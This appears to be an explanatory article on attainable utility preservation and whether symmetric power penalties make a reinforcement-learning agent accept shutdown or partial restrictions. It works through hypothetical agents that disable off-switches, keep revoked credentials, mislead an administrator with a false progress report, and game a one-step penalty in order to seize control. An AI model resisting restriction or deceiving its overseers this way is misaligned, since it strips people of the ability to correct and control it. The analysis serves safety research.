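# Symmetric power penalties and whether an AI system accepts partial restrictions

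## What is a symmetric power penalty, and what is a partial restriction?

A symmetric power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward whenever the agent's actions increase or decrease its own power. Power here means the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its present situation. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner developed as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. AUP is meant to keep an agent from accumulating power or damaging its surroundings while it does an ordinary job, and to leave people able to correct it afterwards. Writing on correction mostly deals with shutdown, but an overseer, meaning a person or body with the authority to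 correct or restrict an agent, will often prefer something milder. A partial restriction reduces what the agent can do but leaves it running. It is not obvious whether a penalty that also applies to losses of power helps or hinders that sort of correction.

Suppose an agent is merging duplicate entries in a company's customer records, and its reward grows with the number of entries it has merged by evening. At noon, an administrator tells it that at one o'clock she will withdraw half of its compute and one of its two database credentials. The agent is still supposed to continue the job.

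### Why access is worth keeping

If the agent only maximises its reward, the withdrawal lowers the best total it can reach. With half the compute it merges fewer entries, and without the credential it cannot open some of the tables. So anything that delays the one o'clock withdrawal has some value to the agent, such as copying the credential to a second location, starting extra processes on other machines, or persuading the administrator that the job is urgent. This is true even if the reward places no value on compute itself. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, except that the agent would then lose all of its future reward instead of part of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the shutdown case as "You can't get coffee if you're dead", and the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early proposal of AUP, repeats the line.

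An older thought experiment is closer to the partial case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells it from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An agent tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing hardware, because leaving any hardware to humans for other purposes would slightly lower its chance of finding the proof. Turner stresses that the agent bears no ill will. It may even predict correctly that people would object, but it chooses the plan most likely to produce the proof.

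*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in which an agent moves between states and its actions determine, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. The paper proves that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and that many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries. Intuitively, if going right leads to a copy of everything on the left and more besides, then the best destination is on the right for more of the possible reward functions. The argument about restrictions is simpler, because removing options from a set can never raise the best score available in it. The score stays the same if the agent had no use for the options it lost,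 as when it gives up half of its idle machines. Otherwise the score falls.

All of this shows that access is useful to such an agent, but not that a real agent would resist losing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that people often conflate: that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he notes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His main target is the far stronger claim that agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, which goes well beyond stalling for an hour over a credential. The distinction still applies in that smaller case, because a system whose training has given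 it other concerns besides the task may simply comply. The penalty calculations describe an agent that maximises the sum it receives, and they apply to other systems only to the extent that those systems behave like one.

### Attainable utility and the AUP reward

To penalise changes in power, designers need to measure power as a number. AUP calculates this number from attainable utility, which is how well the agent could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal optimally from now on. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars the person could get within a year by acting optimally.

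Being good at one goal isn't power, though. A person under physical restraint has little power because nearly *every* goal has become harder, and Turner and colleagues turn that everyday observation into a formula by averaging over many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average over reward functions R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the attainable utility of reward function R from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent weighs later reward against earlier reward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent permanently stuck in one state then has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states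 has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random draws is 2/3 on average. Similarly, a free choice among four states gives 4/5. A restriction that closed two of the four would reduce the agent's power to 2/3, still well above the 1/2 of an agent stuck in one state.

Nobody can average over all possible goals in practice, so AUP uses a short list of auxiliary goals. These are goals the agent is not pursuing, and they serve only to measure how its abilities change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward like this:

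R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / Scale(s)

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action under consideration, ∅ is doing nothing, and R is the ordinary task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a now and then switches to pursuing goal i as well as it can. For each auxiliary goal, the formula takes the absolute difference between how well the agent could do after the action and how well it could do after doing nothing. It then adds up these differences, divides by a scaling term, multiplies by λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

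The penalty weight λ sets how heavily changes in power are penalized relative to task reward. Turner and colleagues read it loosely as the designer's suspicion that the task reward is wrong, so the less the designer trusts the reward, the more cautious the agent should be. Auxiliary rewards have no natural unit, so the scaling term keeps the penalty from doubling when all of them are doubled. One choice for this term is the total of the auxiliary values under inaction, which means an action that wipes out every auxiliary ability gets a penalty of exactly λ, whatever the units. The 2018 post instead used the impact of making a single paperclip. A later version, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), drops the scaling term and divides by the number of auxiliary goals, so the penalty is an average. In tests in a game based on Conway's Game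 of Life, a single auxiliary goal was enough to cut side effects, and a high enough λ made the agent stop moving altogether.

The worry is about people's abilities, but *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in, partly because an account of what all of humanity can attain would be very complicated. In his thesis, Turner describes the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one, once its designers have worked out what that is. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including one the designers forgot to specify.

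The bars around each difference mean that the formula takes the size of each goal's change before adding, so an agent cannot cancel a gain in one ability with a loss in another. Suppose two auxiliary goals each have an attainable utility of 5, and an action raises one to 7 and lowers the other to 3. The total is still 10, but the changes counted in the penalty add up to 4. A restriction only removes options, so it cannot make the agent better at any goal. With no gains to offset the losses, a single number for power gives the same result as the full list of goals.

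### Penalty shapes and baselines

AUP's penalty is symmetric because it penalizes the absolute change. Designers can instead penalize only losses of ability (a decreases-only penalty) or only gains (an increases-only penalty). Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that this choice is independent of the other choices in designing an impact penalty. Their own measure, relative reachability, measures how many states of the world the agent can still reach, and how quickly, and it penalizes only reductions. If d is the drop in value relative to the comparison, the relative reachability penalty is d when d is positive and zero otherwise, while AUP's penalty is the absolute value of d. Krakovna and colleagues note that relative reachability could equally use the absolute value, and AUP could use the one-sided penalty.

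Turner and colleagues concede in *Conservative Agency* that penalising an agent for getting better at things looks confusing at first, since nobody minds if the agent improves at the correct goal. But suppose the agent predicts that it will be switched off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would then leave its auxiliary abilities much higher than deactivation would. A decreases-only penalty ignores that difference, while a penalty that counts gains registers it, a point they went on to test in small gridworlds. They also penalise losses because an agent that puts all its resources into one goal can no longer pursue the others. Turning the planet into paperclips, for example, uses up energy that nobody can recover.

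Whether an agent's power counts as higher or lower after it acts depends on the baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. In a toy example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can never return to the starting state. A penalty with the starting-state baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt, even though its task has nothing to do with sushi.

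An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current situation with what it would be if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer eats in that imagined history too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But the imagined history drifts away from the real one, and this creates a different strange incentive. In another toy world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase broke in the imagined history, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

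AUP's formula uses a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, it compares what would follow from the agent's action with what would follow if the agent did nothing at that step, given everything it has done so far. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the moment of the rescue, so it has nothing to gain from breaking the vase later. Doing nothing always has zero penalty because the formula is then comparing inaction with itself. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

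The data job shows how much the baselines can differ. At half past twelve, the starting-state baseline is the power the agent had when the job began in the morning. The inaction baseline is the power it would have if it had sat idle all day. The step-by-step baseline is the power it would have if it sat idle from half past twelve onwards. The administrator's deadline is still half an hour away, so if the agent looks only one moment ahead, the withdrawal hasn't happened in either branch and the comparison misses most of it. The remedy in both papers is to run the two branches forward, with the agent idle in each after its first action, until the delayed effects show up.

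### Imposed and requested restrictions

Overseers can restrict an agent in many ways short of switching it off. Four common ones are enough to work with:

- revoking permissions, such as a database credential or the right to send email;
- cutting compute;
- moving the agent into a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach outside systems;
- asking for resources back, such as unspent funds or rented machines.

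*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a software design that includes a partial restriction called Narrow, which lets an agent continue with a strict subset of its earlier capabilities.

For a penalty that compares acting with doing nothing, the type of restriction matters less than whether it takes effect if the agent does nothing. An imposed restriction takes effect whether or not the agent cooperates, as when an administrator revokes a credential on her own server. A requested restriction takes effect only if the agent acts, for example by transferring money out of an account it controls.

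Overseers usually impose permission revocations, compute cuts and sandboxes, and usually request the return of resources, though not always. The administrator can request a revocation by asking the agent to delete its own copy of the credential, and a bank can impose the return of funds by reversing a payment. Some restrictions combine the two, as when an overseer closes the old environment at a fixed hour and asks the agent to move its files into the sandbox before then.

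A small numerical example makes it possible to compare these cases. It is a home-made one, with round numbers that come from no experiment:

| | Full access | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's power | 10 | 6 |
| Task payoff | 3 | 2 |

The penalty weight λ is 0.5 per unit of power. There is no scaling term, so this weight is not comparable with the default λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used with one. Treating power as a single number is harmless here because, as explained above, a restriction moves every auxiliary ability in the same direction or not at all. The agent's task, merging customer records, doesn't change its power, so any penalty comes from the restriction or from the agent's response to it.

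## What do the shutdown experiments show about penalising gains, losses or both?

Shutdown is the most severe restriction an overseer can impose, because it reduces the agent's power to zero. It is also the restriction that AUP's designers, Turner and colleagues, analysed and tested. They want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down. Their argument for the absolute value starts from the aim that the agent accept shutdown.

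Suppose the administrator plans to switch the data-merging agent off at one o'clock instead of halving its compute. With the same round numbers as before, the agent's power is 10 while it runs and 0 once it is off. Finishing the job earns a reward of 3, and λ is 0.5. If the agent does nothing, it is switched off at one and gets no further reward and no penalty. If it blocks the shutdown, it gets the reward of 3 but also has a power of 10, where inaction would have left it with 0. A decreases-only penalty doesn't apply to that gain, so blocking is worth 3. A symmetric penalty subtracts 0.5 × 10 = 5, so blocking is worth −2 and the agent does better to allow the shutdown.

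The reverse case is an agent that switches itself off when nobody was going to. Its power falls from 10 to 0 relative to doing nothing, so now the penalties that count losses apply:

| Penalty shape | Penalty for blocking a planned shutdown | Penalty for an unplanned self-shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases-only | 0 | 5 |
| Increases-only | 5 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 5 | 5 |

Turner and colleagues explain the first column by pointing out that the designers need to be able to give the agent the right goal. They can't do that if the agent is hiding from them, even if it is still capable of pursuing that goal.

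This rules out a penalty on losses alone, but it gives no reason to penalise losses as well as gains, since the increases-only penalty discourages blocking just as strongly. The second column gives a reason, but a fairly weak one, because an agent whose job is worth 3 already has something to lose by switching itself off.

### When blocking stops being worthwhile

*Towards a New Impact Measure* turns the argument into a condition. The post uses an older form of the penalty, in which every goal has a utility between 0 and 1 and an agent that is off can attain 0 on all of them. Designers divide the penalty by a budget, which is the number of small impacts they are willing to tolerate (N) multiplied by the size of one such impact (the impact unit). Suppose that preventing shutdown is the best action for the agent's task, and let U be the additional utility, after penalties, that the agent expects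 if it stays on. By Theorem 3 of the post, the agent stops preventing shutdown whenever

U < Penalty(prevent) / (N × impact unit)

In the proof, doing nothing always has zero penalty, so the agent will prevent shutdown only if doing so earns more utility than its penalty. Utility can't exceed 1, so a scaled penalty above 1 is enough to deter the agent in any task. The theorem also applies to anything in the environment that might disable the agent, even if it wasn't built as an off-switch.

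According to a companion result, an agent that would already rather do nothing than disable or press its switch keeps that preference when designers add the penalty. This is because the penalty can only make the other two actions less attractive.

The post illustrates the theorem with a robot in a row of three squares. Its three auxiliary goals are to be in the left, middle and right square. The robot assigns a 95% probability to a human switching it off. If it disables the switch, it can attain a utility of 1 on each goal. If it does nothing, it can do so only in the 5% of cases where the human leaves it running. The difference is 0.95 for every goal, and with N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9. No task can yield that much utility, so the robot will leave the switch alone even if it can finish its task only by disabling it.

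The robot also incurs a penalty for switching itself off. In the 5% of cases where the human would have left it running, it gives up its chance at all three goals, which is an average loss of 0.05, or a scaled penalty of 0.1. The post describes AUP as encouraging an agent to be "respectful of the expected status quo", and here the penalties depend on what the robot expects the human to do. If the robot estimates a probability p that the human will switch it off, disabling the switch has a penalty of 2p and self-shutdown has a penalty of 2(1 − p). Switching itself off a little early therefore carries almost no penalty if the robot is sure it is about to be switched off, but a penalty of nearly 2 if it expects to run all day.

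The robot cannot exploit this by disabling the switch early, while nobody is thinking of using it. At p = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.002, but the benefit is also tiny, because the shutdown it prevents had only a 0.1% chance of happening. For a robot already in its target square, the benefit is p and the penalty is 2p, so the penalty is twice the benefit at every probability. The post follows such a robot as it sees the human reach for the switch after all. The robot now expects a shutdown, but its baseline has changed along with its forecast, and it still does nothing.

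The factor of 2 comes from the budget, though, which designers choose. If N times the impact unit were larger than 1, the penalty in this example would be smaller than the benefit, and the robot would disable the switch. Turner judges in the post that a cautious budget will almost always put the penalty well above 1, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### The Correction gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested the argument in a gridworld, a small grid on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The relevant level, called Correction, contains an off-switch and a goal square. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it disables the switch by touching it. Unless it does this within two time steps, it shuts down and the episode ends. A yellow indicator appears one step before the shutdown and turns red at shutdown. If the agent disables the switch, the episode continues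 until it reaches the goal or 20 steps have passed.

Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but the agent can't get there within two steps, so it has to disable the switch first. The experimenters also kept a score that the agent couldn't see, which subtracted 2 for disabling the switch. On that score, an agent that disables the switch and reaches the goal gets −1 and an agent that lets itself be shut down gets 0, so the best result in this level is to leave the task unfinished.

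The full AUP agent in this experiment is a planner that has a perfect model of the level and works out the best course of action nine steps ahead. Its penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state, with λ at 0.67 and the discount γ at 0.996. A separate agent learned the attainable utilities of those goals over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. Although none of the 30 goals refers to the switch, the penalty still depends on it, because an agent that is off can't pursue any of them.

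Four other levels tested for different faults:

- in Options, the agent should not push a crate irretrievably into a corner;
- in Damage, it should not bump into a person who is pacing back and forth;
- in Offset, it should not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt;
- in Interference, it should not stop a pallet that is on its way to someone.

The researchers then ran an ablation study, changing parts of the design to see which mattered. They compared the variants with relative reachability, the older penalty on lost reachable states, and with an ordinary agent that had no penalty.

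| Agent | How it differs from full AUP | Correction | Other levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | Pass | None |
| Decrease AUP | Penalizes losses only | Fail | None |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the starting state | Fail | Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Pass | Offset |
| Model-free AUP | Learns without a model and compares one step ahead | Fail | None |
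| Relative reachability | Penalizes lost reachability, with an inaction baseline | Fail | Offset |
| Standard | Has no penalty | Fail | Options, Damage |

Decrease AUP is the most informative comparison because it differs from AUP only in ignoring gains. It uses the same planner, auxiliary goals, λ and baseline, and it behaves well in the other four levels. In Correction, it has no penalty for avoiding shutdown, so it disables the switch. Relative reachability fails for the same reason, as *Towards a New Impact Measure* had predicted a year earlier.

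Inaction AUP passes because an agent that had never acted would have been shut down after two steps, so staying on is a large deviation from that outcome. Starting-state AUP compares the agent's abilities with those it had at the start, when it was running and could still disable the switch. An agent that has disabled the switch is also running, so its abilities have hardly changed and the penalty stays small.

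Turner and colleagues report that the ablation results were all-or-nothing at suitable settings and didn't depend on how far ahead the planner compared outcomes, as long as that range included the relevant events. They also expect that relative reachability would pass all five levels if it used the absolute value and a stepwise inaction baseline. They didn't run that version, but the prediction fits their results, which suggest that the penalty's shape and baseline matter more than how it measures ability.

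### Why a one-step comparison misses the shutdown

Model-free AUP penalises gains and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, but it still disables the switch. This happens because Qᵢ(s, ∅), the attainable utility after inaction, assumes that the agent does nothing for only *one step* before it pursues auxiliary goal i. For almost any goal, the best thing to do after that step is to disable the switch. The baseline should therefore represent an agent that accepts shutdown, but it actually represents one that avoids shutdown slightly later.

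Turner and colleagues show the size of the error with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it collects 1 at every step from then on, and the total after discounting is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.996 this is 250. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, which the paper values at γ / (1 − γ), or 249, a difference of only 1. If the agent had instead stayed idle through the second step, it would have been switched off and could have attained nothing more, so the penalty for disabling the switch should have been the full 250 before scaling.

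The full AUP planner avoids the error by keeping the agent idle in both branches until step nine and then comparing auxiliary abilities. By then, an agent that disabled the switch is still running and one that did nothing is off, so the comparison includes the whole difference.

This works only if the comparison extends past the moment of shutdown. A nine-step comparison is long enough when shutdown is two steps away. The data-merging agent learns at noon that it will be shut down at one o'clock, so its comparison would have to cover at least an hour. The agent also needs a model that predicts what happens while it is idle, and a system that only learns values from experience doesn't have one. The learning agent in the 2018 experiments failed its off-switch level for this reason.

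### Whether the penalty on losses helped

Under the published formula, the scaling term in the example with one auxiliary goal is 249, the value of doing nothing for a step. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003 in the one-step comparison and about 0.67 in the longer one. Even 0.67 is less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so if that were the whole penalty, the planner would have disabled the switch and finished the level.

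The rest probably comes from the end of the episode. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. A symmetric penalty counts that as a total loss and adds about another 0.67. The two penalties add up to 1.34, which is more than the reward for the task, so the agent stays put. This calculation is rough and assumes that the experimenters' code follows the formula in the paper, but it fits the other results. Decrease AUP is penalised only for ending the episode, which leaves it a net reward of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so it goes ahead. Model-free AUP incurs the same 0.67 plus a negligible penalty for the switch, and it also goes ahead.

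It also explains why Model-free AUP leaves the switch alone when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues note that the penalty for finishing *any* level is then larger than the reward, so the agent never reaches the goal. It therefore has no reason to interfere with the switch.

So the penalty on losses seems to have helped the full AUP agent pass, but only because this task destroys the agent's abilities when it ends, which merging customer records doesn't do. By the same arithmetic, an increases-only penalty with the same λ and scaling would have been 0.67, too small to stop the agent, while a λ somewhat above 1 would have been enough. The ablation had no such variant, although Turner later tried a differently scaled increases-only formula on the same level. The experiment does show that counting losses alone fails here.

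### Would a symmetric agent want to stay on?

A commenter in a 2020 forum discussion of AUP thought that the symmetry would have the opposite effect. Shutdown takes an agent's power to zero, so an agent penalised for every change in power should want to avoid it. The commenter contrasted this with utility indifference, which tries to make an agent indifferent to being switched off. If AUP agents do want to avoid shutdown, the commenter argued, safety depends on AUP always keeping them too weak to resist. Turner replied that this is much less of a problem if the penalty counts increases relative to the agent doing nothing.

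Turner's reply changes both the shape of the penalty and the baseline, but when a shutdown happens by default, changing the baseline is enough. An agent that does nothing ends up with no power, so even a penalty that counts losses doesn't penalise it for accepting the shutdown. The full AUP agent in Correction used a symmetric penalty and let the shutdown happen. In the comments under the 2018 post, Turner (as TurnTrout) gave the same answer about an agent that people are about to put in a box.

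The commenter's reasoning does hold if the penalty compares the agent's power after shutdown with its current power. It also holds if the agent has to carry out the shutdown itself, as the robot's penalty of 2(1 − p) shows. The baseline doesn't remove the agent's ordinary reason for staying on, which is the reward it would lose by not finishing its task. The agent therefore accepts shutdown only if the penalty for blocking it is larger than what the agent would gain by blocking, and Theorem 3 depends on this condition.

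### How far the results carry

The Correction level contains no information about whether a shutdown comes from an overseer's decision or an accident. In the comments under TurnTrout's 2018 post, one reader pointed out that the off-switch in this kind of level could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or a mere obstacle, which it should remove. Another commenter credits the point to a participant called Vika. A penalty on gains produces the same behaviour in both cases, so the agent wrongly leaves the obstacle in place. It would need to know the source of the shutdown to behave correctly in both. Passing Correction therefore shows that the agent leaves an expected shutdown alone, whoever or whatever causes it.

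The worlds are also very small, with dozens of states, no random events and one possible side effect per level. Turner calls them toy gridworlds in his thesis. In a 2020 follow-up, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions of states and some random events. In one task, the AUP agent caused 39% as many side effects as an agent without the penalty and earned slightly more reward. In another, the penalty reduced side effects by only about a quarter.

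But those tasks measured damage to patterns of cells and had no off-switch. The SafeLife agent also learned its auxiliary values with a neural network and compared acting with a single step of inaction, much as Model-free AUP does in the gridworlds. So the version of AUP that worked at a larger scale uses the same kind of comparison as the version that failed Correction. The version that passed needed a perfect model of its world, which is easy to supply for a world with a few dozen states but very hard to supply for a company's computer systems.

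Turner has since added a warning to his posts on AUP. The posts treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception that can seriously mislead people about how AI works. He writes that in many cases a reward signal acts more like a setting for how strongly each piece of training data changes the system. This doesn't affect the planner in Correction, which calculates the total reward of each plan and chooses the plan with the highest. But a neural network trained with a power penalty may learn something else. For example, it might learn to avoid the particular switches it met in training without becoming generally reluctant to gain power, and we can't tell from the penalty's formula which of these it will learn.

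The level also has only one kind of restriction, a complete shutdown. The agent either is turned off and loses every auxiliary ability, or disables the switch and keeps them all. Random goals work well as a measure of power here because nearly all of them are impossible for an agent that is off. The effect of revoking a database credential would vary much more between goals, because some need the credential and others don't. A smaller compute allowance might slow progress on most goals without making any impossible. Blocking a partial restriction like these increases the agent's power less than blocking a shutdown, so the penalty is smaller. But the agent also has less task reward to protect, so the penalty doesn't need to be as large.

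## Does a symmetric penalty make an agent resist a restriction imposed on it?

A version of this question came up in 2018, in the comments under *Towards a New Impact Measure*. A commenter described an agent that is almost certain it could seize control from humans and knows they will soon put it in a box where it can achieve much less. The commenter asked whether seizing control or going into the box would have the higher penalty, and guessed the box, because an agent that seizes control keeps its abilities. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, answered that seizing control would. He wrote that impact is "with respect to the status quo", so if the agent goes into the box by default, preventing that has a heavy penalty.

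At one o'clock, the administrator withdraws half of the data-merging agent's compute and one credential, which lowers its power from 10 to 6 and its payoff from 3 to 2. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that allows the withdrawal has the same power as if it had done nothing, so it gets 2 with no penalty. An agent that prevents the withdrawal gets 3 for the job, but it has 4 more units of power than inaction would have left it. With a λ of 0.5, the penalty is 2, so the agent nets 1 and does better to accept the withdrawal.

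The commenter's guess is right for the starting-state baseline, which compares the agent's power with the 10 units it had in the morning. If the agent accepts the withdrawal, it ends up 4 units short, and the penalty of 2 cancels its payoff of 2, leaving 0. If it prevents the withdrawal, its power stays at 10, so it avoids the penalty and gets the full payoff of 3. Resisting therefore gains the agent 3, whereas it would gain only 1 without the penalty, so the penalty makes resistance more attractive.

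The third baseline compares the present with a whole day in which the agent did nothing, and the result depends on why the administrator acted. If she planned the withdrawal before the job began, it also happens on the idle day, and the agent accepts. If she is cutting its access because it merged two different customers by mistake, an idle agent would not have made the mistake and would have kept its access, so the baseline stays at 10 and the agent resists.

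| Baseline | Net payoff from accepting | Net payoff from preventing |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 2 | 1 |
| Starting state | 0 | 3 |
| Inaction since morning, planned withdrawal | 2 | 1 |
| Inaction since morning, withdrawal after a mistake | 0 | 3 |

These sums count each penalty once. The mistake case matters because overseers often restrict an agent in response to something it did. Turner and colleagues explain that the stepwise baseline is meant to allow for the responses of others, including humans. The baseline treats the mistake as part of the past, so the default includes whatever the administrator is about to do about it.

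None of the five gridworld levels contains a partial restriction, so the experiments don't test the calculations directly. The closest level is Interference, in which only the starting-state agent stopped the pallet from reaching a person. That agent's failure in Correction is weaker support, because Turner and colleagues attribute it to a comparison that misses delayed effects rather than to the penalty on losses.

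### How large the penalty has to be

With the stepwise inaction baseline, whether the agent accepts depends on two quantities. Let ΔP be the power at stake, which is the difference between the agent's power if it prevents the restriction and its power if it does nothing. Let G be the extra task reward it gets by preventing it. Resisting adds G to the agent's total and subtracts λ · ΔP, so the agent accepts whenever

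λ · ΔP > G

In the example, the penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the gain of 1, and any λ above 0.25 would have been enough. A complete shutdown would put 10 units of power and a reward of 3 at stake, so it would need a λ above 0.3. The milder restriction needs a slightly smaller λ here, but other numbers could reverse that, because the threshold is the task reward the agent saves for each unit of power it keeps.

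The margin is smaller than it appears. The threshold of 0.25 becomes about 0.83 in the scaled units of the gridworld experiments, if the whole job is worth 1 and the scaling term is the agent's full power of 10. The default λ of 0.67 is below that threshold, so an agent using the default would have prevented the withdrawal.

The condition also covers attempts to change the administrator's mind. Suppose the agent could send her a misleading progress report that makes the withdrawal 10 percentage points less likely. On average, the agent would gain 0.1 in task reward and 0.4 units of power, and the penalty on that power would be 0.2. Both sides of the inequality are smaller than for blocking the withdrawal by the same factor, so an agent that wouldn't block it has no reason to talk her out of it either.

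A symmetric penalty also applies to behaviour that makes a restriction more likely. If a risky way of merging records has a 10% chance of provoking the withdrawal, the agent expects to lose 0.1 in task reward and also incurs a penalty of 0.2. The equivalent effect for shutdown is that the agent avoids actions that would make people switch it off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls this an approval incentive and presents it as a benefit.

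However, one commenter worried that almost any unfamiliar action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, in which case the agent could do very little. The post lists this kind of noise as a possible flaw. Restrictions are probably more common than shutdowns, because overseers have less to lose by imposing them, so the noise could be worse for an agent whose permissions change every week.

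### Restrictions that barely change power

The condition is hardest to meet when a restriction removes something that the task needs but few other goals do. Suppose the administrator tries to revoke the only credential that opens the customer table. Few of the auxiliary goals involve that table, so losing the credential would reduce the agent's power only from 10 to 9.8. But the agent could no longer merge records, and its payoff would fall from 3 to 0. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for keeping the credential is 0.1 and the gain is 3, so the agent keeps it. Designers would need to set λ above 3 / 0.2 = 15 for the agent to give it up.

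A λ of 15 would heavily penalize ordinary work. Renting an extra machine that raised the agent's power by 0.1 would incur a penalty of 1.5, half the value of the whole job. A commenter under the 2018 post gave an extreme example of this general problem. A penalty of 1.01 on every action, just above the most any task can earn there, would meet nearly all of the post's criteria for a good impact measure, but the agent would never do anything.

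Whether any λ works depends on how much the job changes the agent's power. In the running example, merging records doesn't change it, but most jobs would change it a little. If the total change is c, the agent does the job only if λ · c is less than 3, and it gives up the credential only if λ · 0.2 is more than 3. Some value of λ satisfies both conditions only if c is less than 0.2, so the entire job must change the agent's power less than losing the credential does.

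Designers could easily miss this while tuning the agent. Turner and colleagues suggest that it seems possible to lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. If the job changes the agent's power by 0.5, the agent starts doing it once λ drops below 6. The designers would stop there because the agent does its job, although it would still hold on to the credential.

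A restriction with several parts has a similar weakness. In the running example, the administrator withdraws compute and a credential, which together account for 4 units of power and 1 of task reward. Suppose the compute accounts for 3.8 units of power and 0.2 of the reward, and the credential for 0.2 units of power and 0.8 of the reward. The agent could then give up the compute and keep the credential. It would get 2.8 from the job minus a penalty of 0.1, leaving 2.7, compared with 2 for accepting everything and 1 for blocking everything. So every part that the agent could block separately has to meet the condition, as well as the restriction as a whole.

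#### Choosing better auxiliary goals

Designers could instead choose auxiliary goals that depend on whatever overseers are likely to restrict. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of goals related to the task may be enough when an agent can't see its whole environment. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it learned about those goals to measure the impact of a more ambitious job. For the data agent, the auxiliary goals might include exporting customer records or checking addresses. If losing the credential reduced its power from 10 to 5 on such a list, a λ above 0.6 would be enough. But merging records changes the table that all these goals depend on, so it could affect them too, and the agent would then incur a larger penalty for doing its job.

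The most extreme choice is to use the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests this as a special case, which Turner calls elegant and thinks might work. It removes the mismatch completely, because the power and the task reward the agent could lose are now the same quantity. Losing the credential lowers both by 3, so without a scaling term the agent accepts the restriction whenever λ is above 1.

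But the same λ can stop the agent from working. In Turner and colleagues' published formula, attainable utility includes the reward from the current action. If the agent spends a minute merging records instead of idling, its attainable utility is higher by the reward it earns in that minute, and the penalty is λ times that reward. With λ above 1, the penalty exceeds the reward. Turner later changed the formula to leave out immediate reward.

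#### Very capable agents

Turner has also remarked that putting a superintelligence in a box barely reduces its attainable utility. The measure counts everything the agent could do, including what it isn't permitted to do. A sufficiently capable agent might find a flaw in the software or persuade someone to let it out, so its measured power in the box would be close to its power outside.

Turner's answer to the 2018 question depends on the assumption that the box would greatly reduce what the agent could do. If the box changes little, the agent incurs only a small penalty for preventing it or for leaving it later. The agent might also have little to gain by resisting, but with so small a penalty, even a minor convenience could be enough to make it resist. His remark suggests that the penalty least discourages resistance to partial restrictions in the agents that people would most want to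 restrict, but it is informal and no experiment tests it.

### Advance notice and temporary restrictions

As with shutdown, an agent that compares acting with only one step of inaction can block a restriction with almost no penalty if the restriction is announced well in advance.

Another commenter under the 2018 post described how an agent could exploit such a comparison. Suppose the agent could seize control after 100 steps of work. It first builds a device that will set it back by one step unless it idles at least once during the work. At any point in the plan, idling once would delay the takeover by one step, and the device would cause the same delay if the agent never idled. The agent's attainable utilities are therefore the same whether it works or idles, so no single step of the work has a penalty, and the agent can work straight through and take control one step late.

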